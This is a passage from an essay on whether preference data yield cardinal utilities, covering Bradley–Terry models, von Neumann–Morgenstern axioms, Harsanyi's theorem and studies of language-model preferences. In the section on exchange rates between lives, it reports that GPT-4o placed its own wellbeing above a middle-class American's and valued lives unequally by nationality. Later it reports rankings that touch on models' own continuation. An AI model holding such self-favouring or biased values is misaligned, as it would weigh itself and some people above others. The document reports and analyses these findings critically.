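### Differences or ratios?

Even data that fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly leave a choice about what to add up. Take the noise as one unit and let v = e^u. The formula becomes

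P(x over y) = v(x) / [v(x) + v(y)].

Every option now has a positive strength, and the odds between two options are the ratio of their strengths. The u scores and the v scores describe exactly the same behaviour, down to the last percentage point, but they can favour different policies. Here are the four situations from the example of Ann and Ben, with their original scores as u:

| Scores | a | b | c | d | Total under X (a + d) | Total under Y (b + c) | Larger total |
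|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 5 | Y |
| v = e^u | 54.6 | 20.1 | 7.4 | 1 | 55.6 | 27.5 | X |

The choices alone give no reason to prefer utility differences to ratios. Debreu's theorem does not settle this, because its uniqueness result applies only to scales on which differences match the choice rates. If we require differences to match them, only the zero and the unit of the scale remain open. Baccelli and Mongin call a utility of this type "relatively cardinal".

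They still accept cardinal utility scales built from direct comparisons of two exchanges, such as whether somebody would rather trade a toaster for a waffle iron or a waxer for a blender. Their more basic objection to using choice rates is that the conditions in these theorems concern how often people choose an option, not how strongly they prefer it. Reading a utility difference as a strength of preference therefore takes a further argument. They also find it odd to assume that people who waver, or who make mistakes in acting on their preferences, have a precise ordering of preference strengths.

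That last point seems hasty. A person's judgements can vary while the thing being judged stays the same, and someone who misjudges two meals may still enjoy one of them much more. But the variation then comes from the act of judging, so it matters what makes a judgement easy.

### Noticing a difference and caring about it

A small difference can be very easy to notice. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, compare two improvements to a chatbot's reply. One removes an obvious spelling error. The other replaces dangerously wrong medical advice with accurate information. Each improved reply would win nearly 100% of the time, so the Bradley–Terry model treats the improvements as equally large. (They also found that the model did a poor job of predicting what annotators said they would pay for an improvement.)

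A defender can answer that the rates only look equal. Perhaps the spelling correction wins 99% of the time and the medical one 99.9999%, which under the logistic curve makes the second gap three times the first. Nobody could collect enough answers to see this difference directly, but researchers could measure each gap by counting the steps in a series of intermediate replies, each of which beats the one below it about 75% of the time.

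The ladder solves the problem of rates near 100%, but it still counts steps that people can tell apart. Davidson and Marschak noted that people always take six cents over five, and always take thousands of dollars over nothing, so the two gaps would be equal if frequency alone measured their size. Counting steps helps only a little, because anyone who can read numbers prefers $5,000.01 to $5,000 as reliably as two cents to one. A scale of noticeable steps would count every cent the same, for a pauper and a millionaire alike, because it would measure their ability to read numbers.

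Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, put the problem in mathematical form. Direct preference optimisation trains a language model on preferred and rejected replies without a separate reward model, and it normally assumes the same amount of noise for every prompt. They let the noise vary with the prompt:

P(x over y) = σ([r(x) − r(y)] / q),

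where r is the reward, q is the noise for that prompt, and σ is the logistic curve. Multiplying the rewards and the noise for one prompt by the same number leaves every probability unchanged. A 99% rate requires a gap 4.6 times the noise. A gap of 1 with noise of 0.22 would produce it, and so would a gap of 100 with noise of 22. Spelling might be the first case and medicine the second. More answers would pin down the 4.6 more precisely without showing which case is which.

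Khorasani and colleagues also prove when outside information could separate the two. Suppose each comparison has a known margin, in the same units as the reward, and the model's score for the comparison is (gap − margin)/q. For three replies, a, b and c, the true gap from a to b plus the gap from b to c equals the gap from a to c. Adding the first two scores and subtracting the third therefore cancels the gaps. If the margins don't cancel too, q can be calculated from what remains. If all three margins are 1, the result is −1/q, so a result of −0.5 means that q is 2.

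However, the calculation requires margins that are already in units of reward, so some magnitudes have to come from outside the comparisons. The available data would also rarely support it. HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 are public collections of human judgements about chatbot replies, and almost every prompt in them has only one pair of replies. Excluding cases where a reply was paired with itself, the researchers found no prompts that met their condition in HelpSteer2 and 12 of 22,756 in HelpSteer3.

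Annotators for HelpSteer3 also rated how strongly they preferred a reply, on a scale from 1 to 3. Khorasani and colleagues hid one annotator's vote at a time and kept the cases where all the others agreed on the better reply. The hidden vote matched theirs 96.35% of the time when their preferences were weak, and 100% of the time when they were of middle or high strength. This rise in agreement from weak to middle strength is some support for inferring how much better a reply is from how often annotators agree. But agreement could not rise any further between the middle and high groups, even though average strength rose from 2.0 to 2.8. The researchers add that the rise from weak to middle strength could come from a larger gap between the replies or from less noise.

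### One person wavering and many people disagreeing

A 75% preference rate can arise in two ways. Each person might choose a quiet weekend over a party three times out of four, or three people in four might always choose the quiet weekend while the fourth always chooses the party. In the second case, the rate measures how common a preference is, and each person's preference could be mild or strong. The random utility argument concerns a single set of utilities with noise around it, so it covers only the first case.

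Most preference data mix the two. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a result that identifying the types of annotator in a mixed group requires rankings of at least three replies, not just pairwise choices. Gölz and colleagues show that pooling the answers of people who differ can lead to choices with lower average welfare. A split vote among the ETHICS checkers would be even harder to interpret, because the situations might have been close, the checkers' tastes might have differed, or they might have had different typical Americans in mind.

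Asking a language model the same question repeatedly comes closer to the ideal of a single chooser, because a fresh conversation contains no memory of the last answer. Mazeika and colleagues repeat each question with the two options in both orders and combine the counts. Some of the variation in the answers still has nothing to do with value. A model that always picked the first option would choose each outcome half the time, so its combined counts would look the same as those of a model that was indifferent between the outcomes.

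As Whitfill and Slocum point out, preference datasets typically hold only one label for each pair, which is too few to estimate how often people disagree. Publishing the votes of the seven ETHICS checkers would have helped only to a limited extent, because seven votes out of seven are compatible with a true agreement rate as low as 65%. A unanimous verdict could therefore reflect a fairly small gap between the outcomes or an enormous one.

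### Where noise might track importance

In some domains, people could still disagree less when one option is better by a larger amount. The most promising domains are those where the options differ only in amount, such as ten or twenty minutes of the same headache. The comparisons are then about equally hard to understand, and hesitation may come mainly from how close the options are. It would also help if people concentrated harder when more was at stake. Their judgments would then be less noisy for larger gaps, so disagreement rates would exaggerate the differences between gaps but still rank them correctly. Spelling and medicine break this pattern because a trivial spelling error can be obvious, while a deadly medical error can take an expert to spot.

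One way to check whether frequency measures importance is to make a difference easier to notice without making it matter more. Suppose a correctly spelled reply beats a misspelled one 80% of the time, and underlining the mistake raises the rate to 99%. Under the logistic curve, the inferred gap more than triples, from 1.39 to 4.60, though the mistake is no worse than before. If frequency does measure importance in a domain, extra time, a clearer layout or practice should barely change the ratios between gaps. Among Davidson and Marschak's students, cycles fell from 13.4% of triples in the first session to 7.4% in the third, which suggests that practice reduces the noise. The ratios would stay the same only if the noise shrank equally for every pair.

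Response times are another source of evidence, assuming people decide faster when the gap is large. Kaufmann (2025), in *ResponseRank*, warns that both response times and agreement among annotators are often noisy and confounded by other factors. For instance, a long reply takes longer to read, whatever its quality. The method therefore uses these signals only to rank nearby comparisons by strength. The paper also provides a measure of how well a model learns the sizes of utility differences, separately from their order. Even when the two signals agree, both could be wrong for the same reason. A glaring spelling mistake, for example, is quick to spot and easy to agree on, even if it matters little.

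A more demanding check is whether the scale also predicts choices involving gambles. Mazeika and colleagues examine whether language models have the expected utility property, which holds when the utility of a gamble equals the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The outcomes with u scores of 4, 2 and 0 can serve as an example. If u is the right scale, a coin toss between the best and the worst is worth 2, so a chooser should be indifferent between the toss and the middle outcome. If v is the right scale, the toss is worth 27.8 and the middle outcome 7.4, so the chooser should take the toss.

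## Would choices between gambles make the scores cardinal?

The original scores for the four situations (4, 3, 2 and 0) and the stretched ones (10, 3, 2 and 0) give the same ranking of outcomes without risk, but choices between gambles can distinguish them. Suppose Ann can have b for certain or a gamble that gives her a with some probability and d otherwise. She would refuse the gamble if a had a 1% chance and accept it at 99%, so at some probability in between she doesn't mind which she gets. If she values gambles by their average score, that probability is 75% under the original scores, since 0.75 × 4 = 3, and 30% under the stretched ones.

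In 1944 von Neumann and Morgenstern worked out when answers like Ann's form a scale. Her preferences have to satisfy four axioms. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) states them roughly as follows, where each option may be a certain outcome or a gamble.

1. Completeness: of any two options, Ann finds at least one as good as the other.
2. Transitivity: if she finds x at least as good as y, and y at least as good as z, she finds x at least as good as z.
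3. Independence: if she prefers x to y, she still prefers x when both come with the same chance of getting z instead.
4. Continuity: if she prefers x to y and y to z, some gamble between x and z is better than y, and another is worse.

Continuity ensures that Ann has a point of indifference. Continuity would fail if she refused every gamble with any risk of d, however small. Independence allows her to swap an option for an equally good one inside a larger gamble. On a scale where a is 1 and d is 0, suppose her points of indifference put b at 0.75 and c at 0.5. In a coin toss between b and c, she can then replace b with a 75% chance of a and c with a 50% chance of a. The toss becomes a 62.5% chance of a, with d otherwise, so its utility is 0.625, the average of 0.75 and 0.5.

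The same substitution works for any gamble, so Ann always prefers the one with the higher average utility. If her choices break the axioms, no set of utilities has averages that rank all the gambles as she does.

### Why only the zero and the unit stay open

Suppose another set of scores, V, also reproduces Ann's choices by averaging. If U(x) is the probability at which she is indifferent between x and the gamble on a and d, then V has to satisfy

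V(x) = U(x)·V(a) + [1 − U(x)]·V(d) = V(d) + [V(a) − V(d)]·U(x).

Choosing V(a) and V(d) fixes every other score, so V is a positive affine transformation of U. Squaring the scores would keep their order but change b's score to 0.5625, which would wrongly imply that Ann is indifferent between b and a gamble with a 56.25% chance of a.

| Scores for a, b, c, d | Chance of a that matches b | Chance of a that matches c | Preferred coin toss |
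|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 2, 0 | 75% | 50% | b or c |
| 10, 3, 2, 0 | 30% | 20% | a or d |
| 18, 16, 14, 10 | 75% | 50% | b or c |

Ann's choices between gambles therefore give her a cardinal scale without any assumption about noise or a link function. The last column matches the earlier choice between policies, because Ann prefers a toss between b and c to a toss between a and d exactly when u(b) + u(c) is larger than u(a) + u(d). But either result of the toss would happen to Ann, whereas policy X puts her in a and Ben in d.

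### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi used the theory of gambles to argue for adding utilities across people. His aggregation theorem assumes that each person's ranking of gambles satisfies the axioms, and that the moral ranking, which orders gambles by how good they are overall, satisfies them too. It also assumes a principle called ex ante Pareto: a gamble that is at least as good for everyone is at least as good overall, and strictly better overall if it is better for someone. It follows that the moral ranking goes by a sum of everyone's von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, each multiplied by a positive weight. (Harsanyi had a second argument, about an impartial observer who might turn out to be anyone.)

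Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's proof of the theorem is simple enough to adapt to Ann and Ben. Compare two coin tosses:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First toss | Ann in b, Ben in c | Ann in d, Ben in d |
| Second toss | Ann in b, Ben in d | Ann in d, Ben in c |

Ann has an even chance of b or d in both tosses, and Ben has an even chance of c or d. By ex ante Pareto the tosses are equally good overall. Write W(b, c) for the overall value of having Ann in b and Ben in c, and set W(d, d) to zero. The value of each toss is the average of its two results, so

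W(b, c) = W(b, d) + W(d, c).

The first term on the right varies only with Ann's situation, and the second only with Ben's. While Ben stays in d, the moral ranking of gambles must match Ann's own, so the first term must be her utility times a positive weight. The same reasoning applies to Ben. The sum across people thus comes from averaging across probabilities.

An egalitarian can object to counting the two tosses as equally good. The second toss always leaves one person in d while the other does better, but under the first they might both do well or both end up in d. Greaves notes in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that anyone who thinks equality matters in itself has a principled reason to reject ex ante Pareto.

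The theorem also doesn't determine the weights, so it doesn't establish how many of Ann's units equal one of Ben's. Greaves accepts that Harsanyi established at most a weighted form of utilitarianism.

### A sum of what?

The economist Amartya Sen objected to calling even the weighted sum a total of welfare. Suppose that welfare in the four situations is 16, 9, 4 and 0 for both Ann and Ben, but each of them values gambles by the average square root of welfare. Their utilities are then 4, 3, 2 and 0, and they make the choices described above. With equal weights, the sum of utilities is higher under Y, by 5 to 4, but total welfare is higher under X, by 16 to 13. Adding square roots of welfare is a form of prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to gains for people who are badly off.

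The economist John Weymark developed the objection. We could rank gambles by the square of their average utility instead of the average itself. The order of the gambles would not change, since squaring preserves the order of numbers that are zero or more. But the certain outcomes would now score 16, 9, 4 and 0, and the moral ranking would go by (√v₁ + √v₂)², where v₁ and v₂ are the two people's new scores, instead of by a plain sum. The scale is unique only if we require plain averages of the scores to reproduce the choices. *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* (Fleurbaey and Mongin, 2015) quotes Weymark's 1991 verdict that "the use of such representations is arbitrary". It also quotes Sen's complaint that the theorem contains "no independent concept of individual utilities" that could be summed to give social welfare.

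Harsanyi replied that adding these utilities while refusing to call them welfare would be a "cumbersome camouflage operation". He has a point if the task is only to choose between X and Y. Sen's objection doesn't change the mathematics, so anyone who accepts the theorem's assumptions and equal weights has to choose Y, whatever they call the numbers. But the objection matters to someone who wants the policy with the most total welfare and doesn't yet know whether utility measures welfare.

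We could close the gap by assuming Bernoulli's hypothesis, that one gamble is at least as good for a person as another exactly when its average welfare is at least as high. Welfare would then be a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility. But the hypothesis implies that a guaranteed welfare of 8 is as good for Ann as a coin toss between 16 and 0. If Ann prefers the guaranteed 8, perhaps we have overestimated how much better 16 is than 8, or perhaps she is right to be cautious about her own welfare. We can't tell which from her choices between gambles, because both explanations predict the same choices.

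### Was there a precise quantity to miss?

Greaves defends Harsanyi by questioning whether "well-being" ever referred to one exact quantity. She imagines someone moving cubic packages who asks whether a package twice as big needs a doorway twice as wide. Everyone agrees which of two cubes is bigger, but "twice as big" could mean twice the side length, face area or volume, and ordinary usage doesn't settle which. Likewise, people knew that some lives were better than others, and that $100 helps a person more when they are poor, without having an exact scale in mind. On this view, Harsanyi made a vague word precise, much as modern physicists define "mass" as one of the two quantities that Newton's term could have meant.

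Greaves also argues that the rival scales are hard to specify. One could count the distinguishable steps between two states of happiness, or measure how fast certain neurons fire, but neither measure necessarily reflects how much a change matters to someone. Choices between gambles at least show what a person thinks is worth risking, and for what. She calls her discussion of what the word meant preliminary and her conclusion about it tentative.

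Under her reply, Harsanyi may call his utilities "welfare", but nobody else has to. If "welfare" is as vague as "twice as big", then "Y has more total welfare than X" can be true under one precise definition and false under another. Someone who finds a different scale more relevant to helping people is equally free to use it.

Other defences draw on measurement theory, the study of when numbers can represent things. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk report the philosopher John Broome's comparison of a gamble to a pair of scales. If a coin toss between a banana and a coconut is as good for someone as an apple for sure, it is as if the banana and the coconut in one pan balanced two apples in the other. The banana would then be better than the apple by as much as the apple is better than the coconut. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, examines two such defences.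 He grants that one, due to Broome and Risse, identifies a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he finds that it gives no compelling moral reason to treat utility as cardinal. The other, also Broome's, needs comparisons of how strongly people prefer things in addition to the axioms, so it assumes evidence about magnitudes that the gambles were meant to provide.

Fleurbaey and Mongin instead begin with a utilitarian who already adds up welfare when there is no risk. They prove that if this utilitarian also ranks gambles in a way that respects the axioms and ex ante Pareto, then under some technical conditions the welfare numbers must be von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities.

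The square-root example shows why. Suppose one coin toss decides which of Ann and Ben goes to a and which to d, and another decides who goes to b and who to c. Total welfare is 16 however the first toss lands and 13 however the second lands, so a utilitarian who adds welfare picks the first. But each person's average utility is 2 in the first toss and 2.5 in the second, so the utilitarian has picked the gamble that is worse for both.

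This is the strongest defence of Harsanyi against Sen, because it starts from the independent notion of welfare that Sen asked for. A utilitarian could still avoid its conclusion by giving up ex ante Pareto or the axioms. Greaves, by contrast, objects that a separate symbol for "true" welfare achieves nothing until somebody says which quantity it stands for.

### Gambles put to language models

The ETHICS data contain no gambles, but Mazeika and colleagues gave the 23 language models in their study some choices involving gambles. The outcomes ranged from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and in most experiments they asked each question ten times. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a preference cycle.

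Some of the gambles stated their probabilities, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. Others left the model to estimate them. For example, a Democrat winning the US presidency in 2028 is in effect a gamble over which Democrat wins. The researchers inferred each gamble's utility from the model's choices, then compared it with the probability-weighted average utility of the possible outcomes. The average gap was smaller in more capable models, as measured by MMLU, a test of knowledge across many subjects. For gambles with unstated probabilities, the correlation between MMLU score and the gap was −0.68.

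This is evidence about magnitudes, because the frequency of a model's choices and its attitude to gambles are separate ways to derive a cardinal scale, and they could have given different results. It also bears on the earlier choice between u and e^u. If a model averaged e^u, a coin toss between outcomes with utilities of 0 and 4 would have a fitted utility of about 3.3, rather than the 2 that comes from averaging u.

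Gambles between close outcomes are less informative. For outcomes at 0 and 0.2, the two predictions are 0.105 and 0.100, too close to tell apart with a few answers. The fitted utilities in the study run from about −3 to 3, so the researchers had room to use wide gaps. A stricter test would check whether u predicts the choices better than e^u and other rival scales, since choices between close outcomes could fit several of them. It would also use uneven odds. A model that placed every gamble halfway between its outcomes would pass a test with even odds but fail badly on a 10% chance. Another approach is to test the axioms one at a time, as *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) does with language models.

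A capable model might also have learned from textbooks to multiply stated probabilities by values. Mazeika and colleagues answer that the gap also shrinks when the probabilities are unstated, which suggests that the models do more than apply a formula to numbers in the prompt.

Even if a model's choices satisfied every axiom, the resulting utilities would represent the model's own preferences. The model chooses which state of the world it would prefer, and the options include a fall in global poverty and a job as a fry cook at McDonald's. Its utilities don't estimate how good anything is for a particular person, and it could still be wrong about what makes people's lives go well.

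A welfare estimator would need choices between gambles about a person's own situation, preferably made by that person. ETHICS workers answering for a typical American would have to guess that person's appetite for risk as well as their tastes. Language models do poorly on a simpler version of this task. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) gives models a statement of someone's preferences and asks about that person's utility, in dollars, for flights, apartments and hotel rooms. The models' answers don't fit a single utility. The paper adds that consistent answers would not show that the utility was accurate for that person.

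Across seven newer models and four subjects, the utilities in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices left out of the fit. Like accuracy on ETHICS, that figure measures only order, so a good fit to ordinary choices can't replace a test with gambles.

### Ten lives for one

Mazeika and colleagues' most striking results are exchange rates between lives. To find them, the researchers estimated the utility of different quantities of the same good, such as lives in Japan or the United States, then fitted a curve for each:

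U(N) = a·ln(N) + b,

where N is the quantity, and a and b are numbers fitted separately for each good. They dropped goods that the curve fitted poorly. An exchange rate comes from finding the quantities at which two curves have the same height. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, about ten lives in the United States matched one in Japan. The model also put its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

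Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the utility curve is ln(N) + 2.3 for Japanese lives and ln(N) for American ones. One Japanese life then has the same utility as ten American lives, 2.3. The rate is ten to one at every quantity because both curves have a slope of 1 in ln(N). If the American slope were 1.2, one Japanese life would match 6.8 American lives, but a hundred Japanese lives would match about 316, or 3.2 each. The researchers combine comparisons in both directions to get a single rate.

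These rates are ordinal facts about which quantities the model is indifferent between, even though they sound like measurements of how much each life is worth. If one Japanese life and ten American lives have the same utility, they still have the same utility after any increasing transformation. The fitted curves help to locate the matching quantities, but a researcher could also find them by asking the model directly about 8, 9, 10 and 11 lives. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a related point about a model that trades tokens for environmental benefits. Multiplying all the weights in that model's utility by a common factor leaves the exchange rates unchanged, and the model's choices can't reveal the factor.

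The rates reveal a troubling bias in GPT-4o's preferences, but they don't show how good either outcome is, or that a Japanese life contains ten times as much welfare as an American one.

The curves don't fit a utilitarian sum well. On a logarithmic curve, going from 10 lives to 100 adds as much utility as going from 100 to 1,000, although the second step involves ten times as many additional people. If the model also maximized expected utility on this curve, it would be indifferent between saving 100 people for certain and a coin toss between saving 10 and saving 1,000, even though the toss would save 505 people on average. Total welfare should normally grow in proportion to the number of similar people saved, so these utilities can't be totals of welfare, even if they predict the model's choices perfectly.

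### The same outcomes in a different task

Mazeika and colleagues checked their utilities by translating the questions, adding typing errors, changing the option labels and inserting logs of unrelated software work. The results stayed highly correlated. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, changed the task instead. They had five models compare outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video-blog script, and with no task. The models could reason before choosing. Each compared every pair of 50 outcomes 20 times in each setting, giving 122,500 answers per model.

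The broad order was stable. The correlation between rankings from different settings averaged 0.96, where 1 means an identical order. But 60.8% of outcomes changed rank by a statistically significant amount between at least two settings. Some of the most alarming findings in the earlier work concerned human lives and the models' own continuation, and these were among the less stable subjects. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions in the video-blog setting and for none in the other three settings.

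Trhlik and colleagues also report shifts in exchange rates, but they define an exchange rate differently, as one outcome's utility divided by another's, with the utility of "no change" set to zero. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest ratio across the five settings was 2.47 times the smallest. The typical shift between two settings was smaller, a factor of 1.55. Some extreme cases probably arise because dividing by a utility close to zero magnifies small errors.

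We therefore can't use the 2.47 to work out how far the rate of ten American lives for one Japanese life would move. It is more relevant to whether the scores are cardinal, because each ratio compares two differences from "no change", and such ratios must stay fixed on a cardinal scale. By this measure, the spacing of the utilities is much less stable than their order.

The same distinction matters for the study's figures on money. The ratio of the utility of saving a life to the utility of receiving a large sum varied by a factor of 1.89. Trhlik and colleagues interpret this as the monetary value of a life nearly doubling, which would follow only if utility rose in proportion to money. If utility rose with the logarithm of the sum, $1 million would have twice the utility of $1,000.

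Trhlik and colleagues leave open whether the task changes what a model prefers or only its guess about what the user expects. Although a preference might reasonably depend on the task, a welfare estimate should not, because a broken leg is just as bad for Ann whether the model is writing a news article or a school essay.

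## Can magnitudes and a zero point be elicited in other ways?

Choices between gambles show how much Ann values a gain only through what she would risk for it. Researchers can ask about the size of a gain more directly by requesting a rating or a price, or by asking which of two improvements is bigger. These questions don't involve risk, but each requires its own assumption. Comparing populations of different sizes also requires a zero point, which takes a different kind of question to elicit.

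### Ratings and degrees of preference

The 2022 video study *How Would The Viewer Feel?* collected the strength of preferences as well as their order. Workers watched two short clips and said which they preferred, and whether slightly or strongly. If workers use "strongly" consistently, every strong preference marks a bigger gap than every slight one. Suppose a worker slightly prefers a to b and strongly prefers c to d. Those answers rule out the stretched scores of 10, 3, 2 and 0, and if Ann's and Ben's units are equal, they settle the choice between the two policies in favour of Y.

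The researchers trained and tested their models only on which clip was more pleasant, so a strong preference had the same effect as a slight one.

Coding the strengths "slightly" as 1 and "strongly" as 2 assumes that strong gaps are exactly twice as large as slight ones. A more cautious approach would be to require only, in the training loss, that strong gaps be larger than slight ones. Even this assumes that a worker uses the same threshold for "strongly" when comparing two kitten videos as when comparing two car crashes.

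People can rate one situation at a time, and their ratings form a cardinal scale if equal steps in the ratings stand for equal steps in welfare. Whitfill and Slocum reject five-point scales because a 5 isn't five times as good as a 1. That requirement is too strict, since the Celsius scale wouldn't meet it either. A cardinal scale only needs the step from 1 to 2 to represent the same change in welfare as the step from 4 to 5. Ratings may not meet this requirement either, because someone who has already given a 5 has no higher mark left for anything better.

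Ratings also tend to be noisier than comparisons. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) ran seven experiments on Mechanical Turk with 100 people each. They randomly assigned each person either to give numbers or to pick the larger of two items. To compare the two groups, they turned the numbers into rankings.

| Task | Error when comparing | Error when scoring | Median time comparing | Median time scoring |
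|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating product taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Counting spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

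Scores did worse than comparisons in every task, even though a set of scores contains a ranking. This is presumably because people don't compare two things by scoring each and subtracting. The taglines and the search results have no correct answers, so "error" there means disagreement between people. Those two tasks most resemble judging pleasantness, and comparing had an advantage of only 2 and 5 percentage points in them.

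The table concerns order, but Shah and colleagues also showed when comparisons give better estimates of size than scores do. With n answers spread evenly over d items, the best method for scores has a worst-case squared error of dσ²/n per item, where σ is the noise in one score. The error for comparisons also shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so comparisons are more accurate when their noise is low enough. However, the guarantee for comparisons weakens as the items get further apart in value, because near-unanimous answers carry little information about size. The result also assumes normally distributed noise of known size. The magnitudes therefore depend on a link function, which brings all the difficulties of inferring size from disagreement.

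Ratings and comparisons can also be used together. Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026), in *The Benefits of Diversity*, treat a rating as a comparison with an imaginary item. A comparison of items b and c depends on the difference between their scores, θ(b) − θ(c), and a rating of item a depends on θ(a) − θ₀, where θ₀ is the imaginary item's score. A single fitting procedure then estimates all the scores, including θ₀, from both kinds of answer.

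This would help with the disconnected groups of scenarios in ETHICS. If raters share the same θ₀, rating a scenario from each group would link the groups, because every rating is relative to the same imaginary item.

Fageot and colleagues tested the method on simulated answers about 100 items. Mixing ratings and comparisons did not improve accuracy by an ordinary measure. It helped when the highest-scoring items mattered most and the ratings were collected first, to choose which items to compare. In one such test, a comparison used eight times as much of the budget as a rating. With the largest budget, the correlation with the true scores was about 0.6 for either kind of answer alone and over 0.9 for a mixture. Spending a tenth of the budget on the rarer kind was enough to get this improvement.

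That measure of accuracy suits a video recommender better than a welfare estimator, because it weights each item by e raised to its true score. An item at −3 counts about 1/400 as much as one at +3, so an estimator tuned this way could be badly wrong about suffering and still look accurate. Reversing the weights would be easy, but nobody has shown that the benefit would hold for real people, whose answers may not follow the curves assumed in the simulation.

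### What would you pay for the better reply?

Whitfill and Slocum address the problem of spelling and medicine by asking for a price. They first prove that no algorithm that receives only labels for the better of two replies, however many, can always find the language model that a developer would like most among the models it could train.

The proof needs just two models and two prompts. Suppose the first model gives better medical advice and the second spells better. One developer cares more about the medicine and prefers the first model, while another cares more about the spelling and prefers the second. Both agree about which reply is better on each prompt, so they supply identical labels. The algorithm must therefore choose the same model for both, and for one of them it chooses wrongly. With Ann and Ben in place of the two prompts, this is the earlier argument about policies X and Y.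 (The theorem treats each label as an error-free record, so it doesn't rule out inferring size from how often people disagree.)

To supply the missing information, Whitfill and Slocum hired five labelers, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers. For each prompt, the labelers saw two replies and stated the most they would pay to get the better one instead of the worse one. Their dataset, CardinalPrefs, has over 25,000 such judgements. The labelers informally reported that naming a price took 6–10% longer than ranking alone.

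In one example, a labeler valued the better reply at 6.34 when the alternative was a spreadsheet error message. In another, two adequate explanations of "nuclear family" differed in value by only 0.13. No money changed hands, and some labels don't involve money at all. For those, labelers gave a reference improvement the value 1 and judged other improvements relative to it.

The training method is a variant of direct preference optimisation. If w is the stated payment for moving from reply y to reply y′, training minimises

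[r(y′) − r(y) − w]²,

where r is the reward that the model implicitly assigns. Ordinary training only pushes r(y′) above r(y), whereas this loss sets a target for the gap.

Training on payments gave a squared error 55.92% lower on held-out payments than ordinary training on rankings did. The payments therefore aren't just noise, since training on noise would not help to predict further payments. But a method trained on payments should predict payments better, so the result can't show that they measure what matters. Whitfill and Slocum also found that the payments cluster more tightly around the middle than a logistic distribution would, which they count against the Bradley–Terry model. That inference looks mistaken, because the model describes the noise when people judge a single pair and doesn't restrict how the gaps themselves vary from pair to pair.

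The comparisons between the trained models are more informative:

| Measure | Trained on rankings | Trained on payments |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the model the labeler prefers overall | 83.29% | 90.27% |
| Favours the preferred reply in a new pair | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by stated payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, weighted by importance as rated by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
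| The same, where the better reply wins on substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| The same, where the better reply wins on style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a test of chatbot replies | 3.80% | 5.9% |

Training on payments barely changed how many pairs the model got right overall, but it got more of the important pairs right and fewer of those about style. In a separate simulation, another reward model supplied the exact gaps, and training on these gave a mean reward 50% higher than training on order alone.

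The first row is the best evidence for adding up the payments. In that experiment, two models differed on only three prompts, so labelers could also judge which model they preferred overall. In the 48 cases where the two training methods led to different choices, the labeler liked the payment-based choice at least as much as the alternative 91.67% of the time, compared with 33.33% for the ranking-based choice. Separate judgements of size thus predicted the labelers' independent overall judgement. A welfare estimator could be tested the same way, with situations in one person's life in place of prompts.

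#### Is a dollar always worth the same?

Whitfill and Slocum assume that $5 is worth five times as much as $1, or more generally that utility is quasi-linear in money, which means each extra dollar adds the same amount of utility however many the person has already spent. That is reasonable for improvements to a chatbot's reply, but it would fail for an ETHICS scenario involving a cancer diagnosis.

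Suppose the utility of money rises with its logarithm. Someone with wealth W would then pay at most

p = W(1 − e^−g)

for an improvement worth g. With $1,000, they would pay $95 for an improvement of 0.1, $632 for an improvement of 1, and $865 for an improvement of 2. The largest improvement is 20 times the smallest, but the payment is only nine times as large, because nobody can pay more than they have. Prices would compress the largest gains and losses. They would also depend on wealth, since somebody with $100,000 would pay $9,516 for the improvement of 0.1.

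Asking people to value improvements relative to a reference improvement avoids both problems. But this works only if people can judge multiples, such as whether recovering from the flu is worth 30 times as much as a good lunch.

#### Dividing by the spread

Some labelers name higher prices than others, so Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeler's values by their standard deviation, a measure of their spread. They justify this with a theorem that multiplying all the rewards by the same positive number leaves the preference between models unchanged. But dividing by each labeler's own standard deviation multiplies different labelers' rewards by different numbers, which the theorem doesn't cover.

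The difference matters because each training example has only one labeler. Suppose one labeler judges medical replies and offers $20 and $40 for two improvements, while another judges spelling and offers 20 and 40 cents. The standard deviations are $10 and 10 cents, so dividing by them gives both labelers values of 2 and 4. The medical and spelling improvements count equally again, which is the problem the payments were supposed to solve. If all labelers received a similar mix of prompts, the division would remove differences in how they use money but keep differences in importance.

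Whitfill and Slocum can treat differences between labelers as a matter of calibration because they want to serve a single preference, which they interpret as the developer's. They note that they therefore do not have to combine preferences across people. Dividing by the standard deviation to compare the welfare of different people would be a much bolder step.

### Comparing steps and packages

Researchers can also ask whether the step from b up to a is bigger than the step from d up to c, which doesn't require any numbers. The answer would rule out either the original scores or the stretched ones, but many sets of scores would still fit it. For example, if the step from d to c is bigger, the scores for a, b, c and d could be 4, 3, 2 and 0, or 4, 3, 2 and −50.

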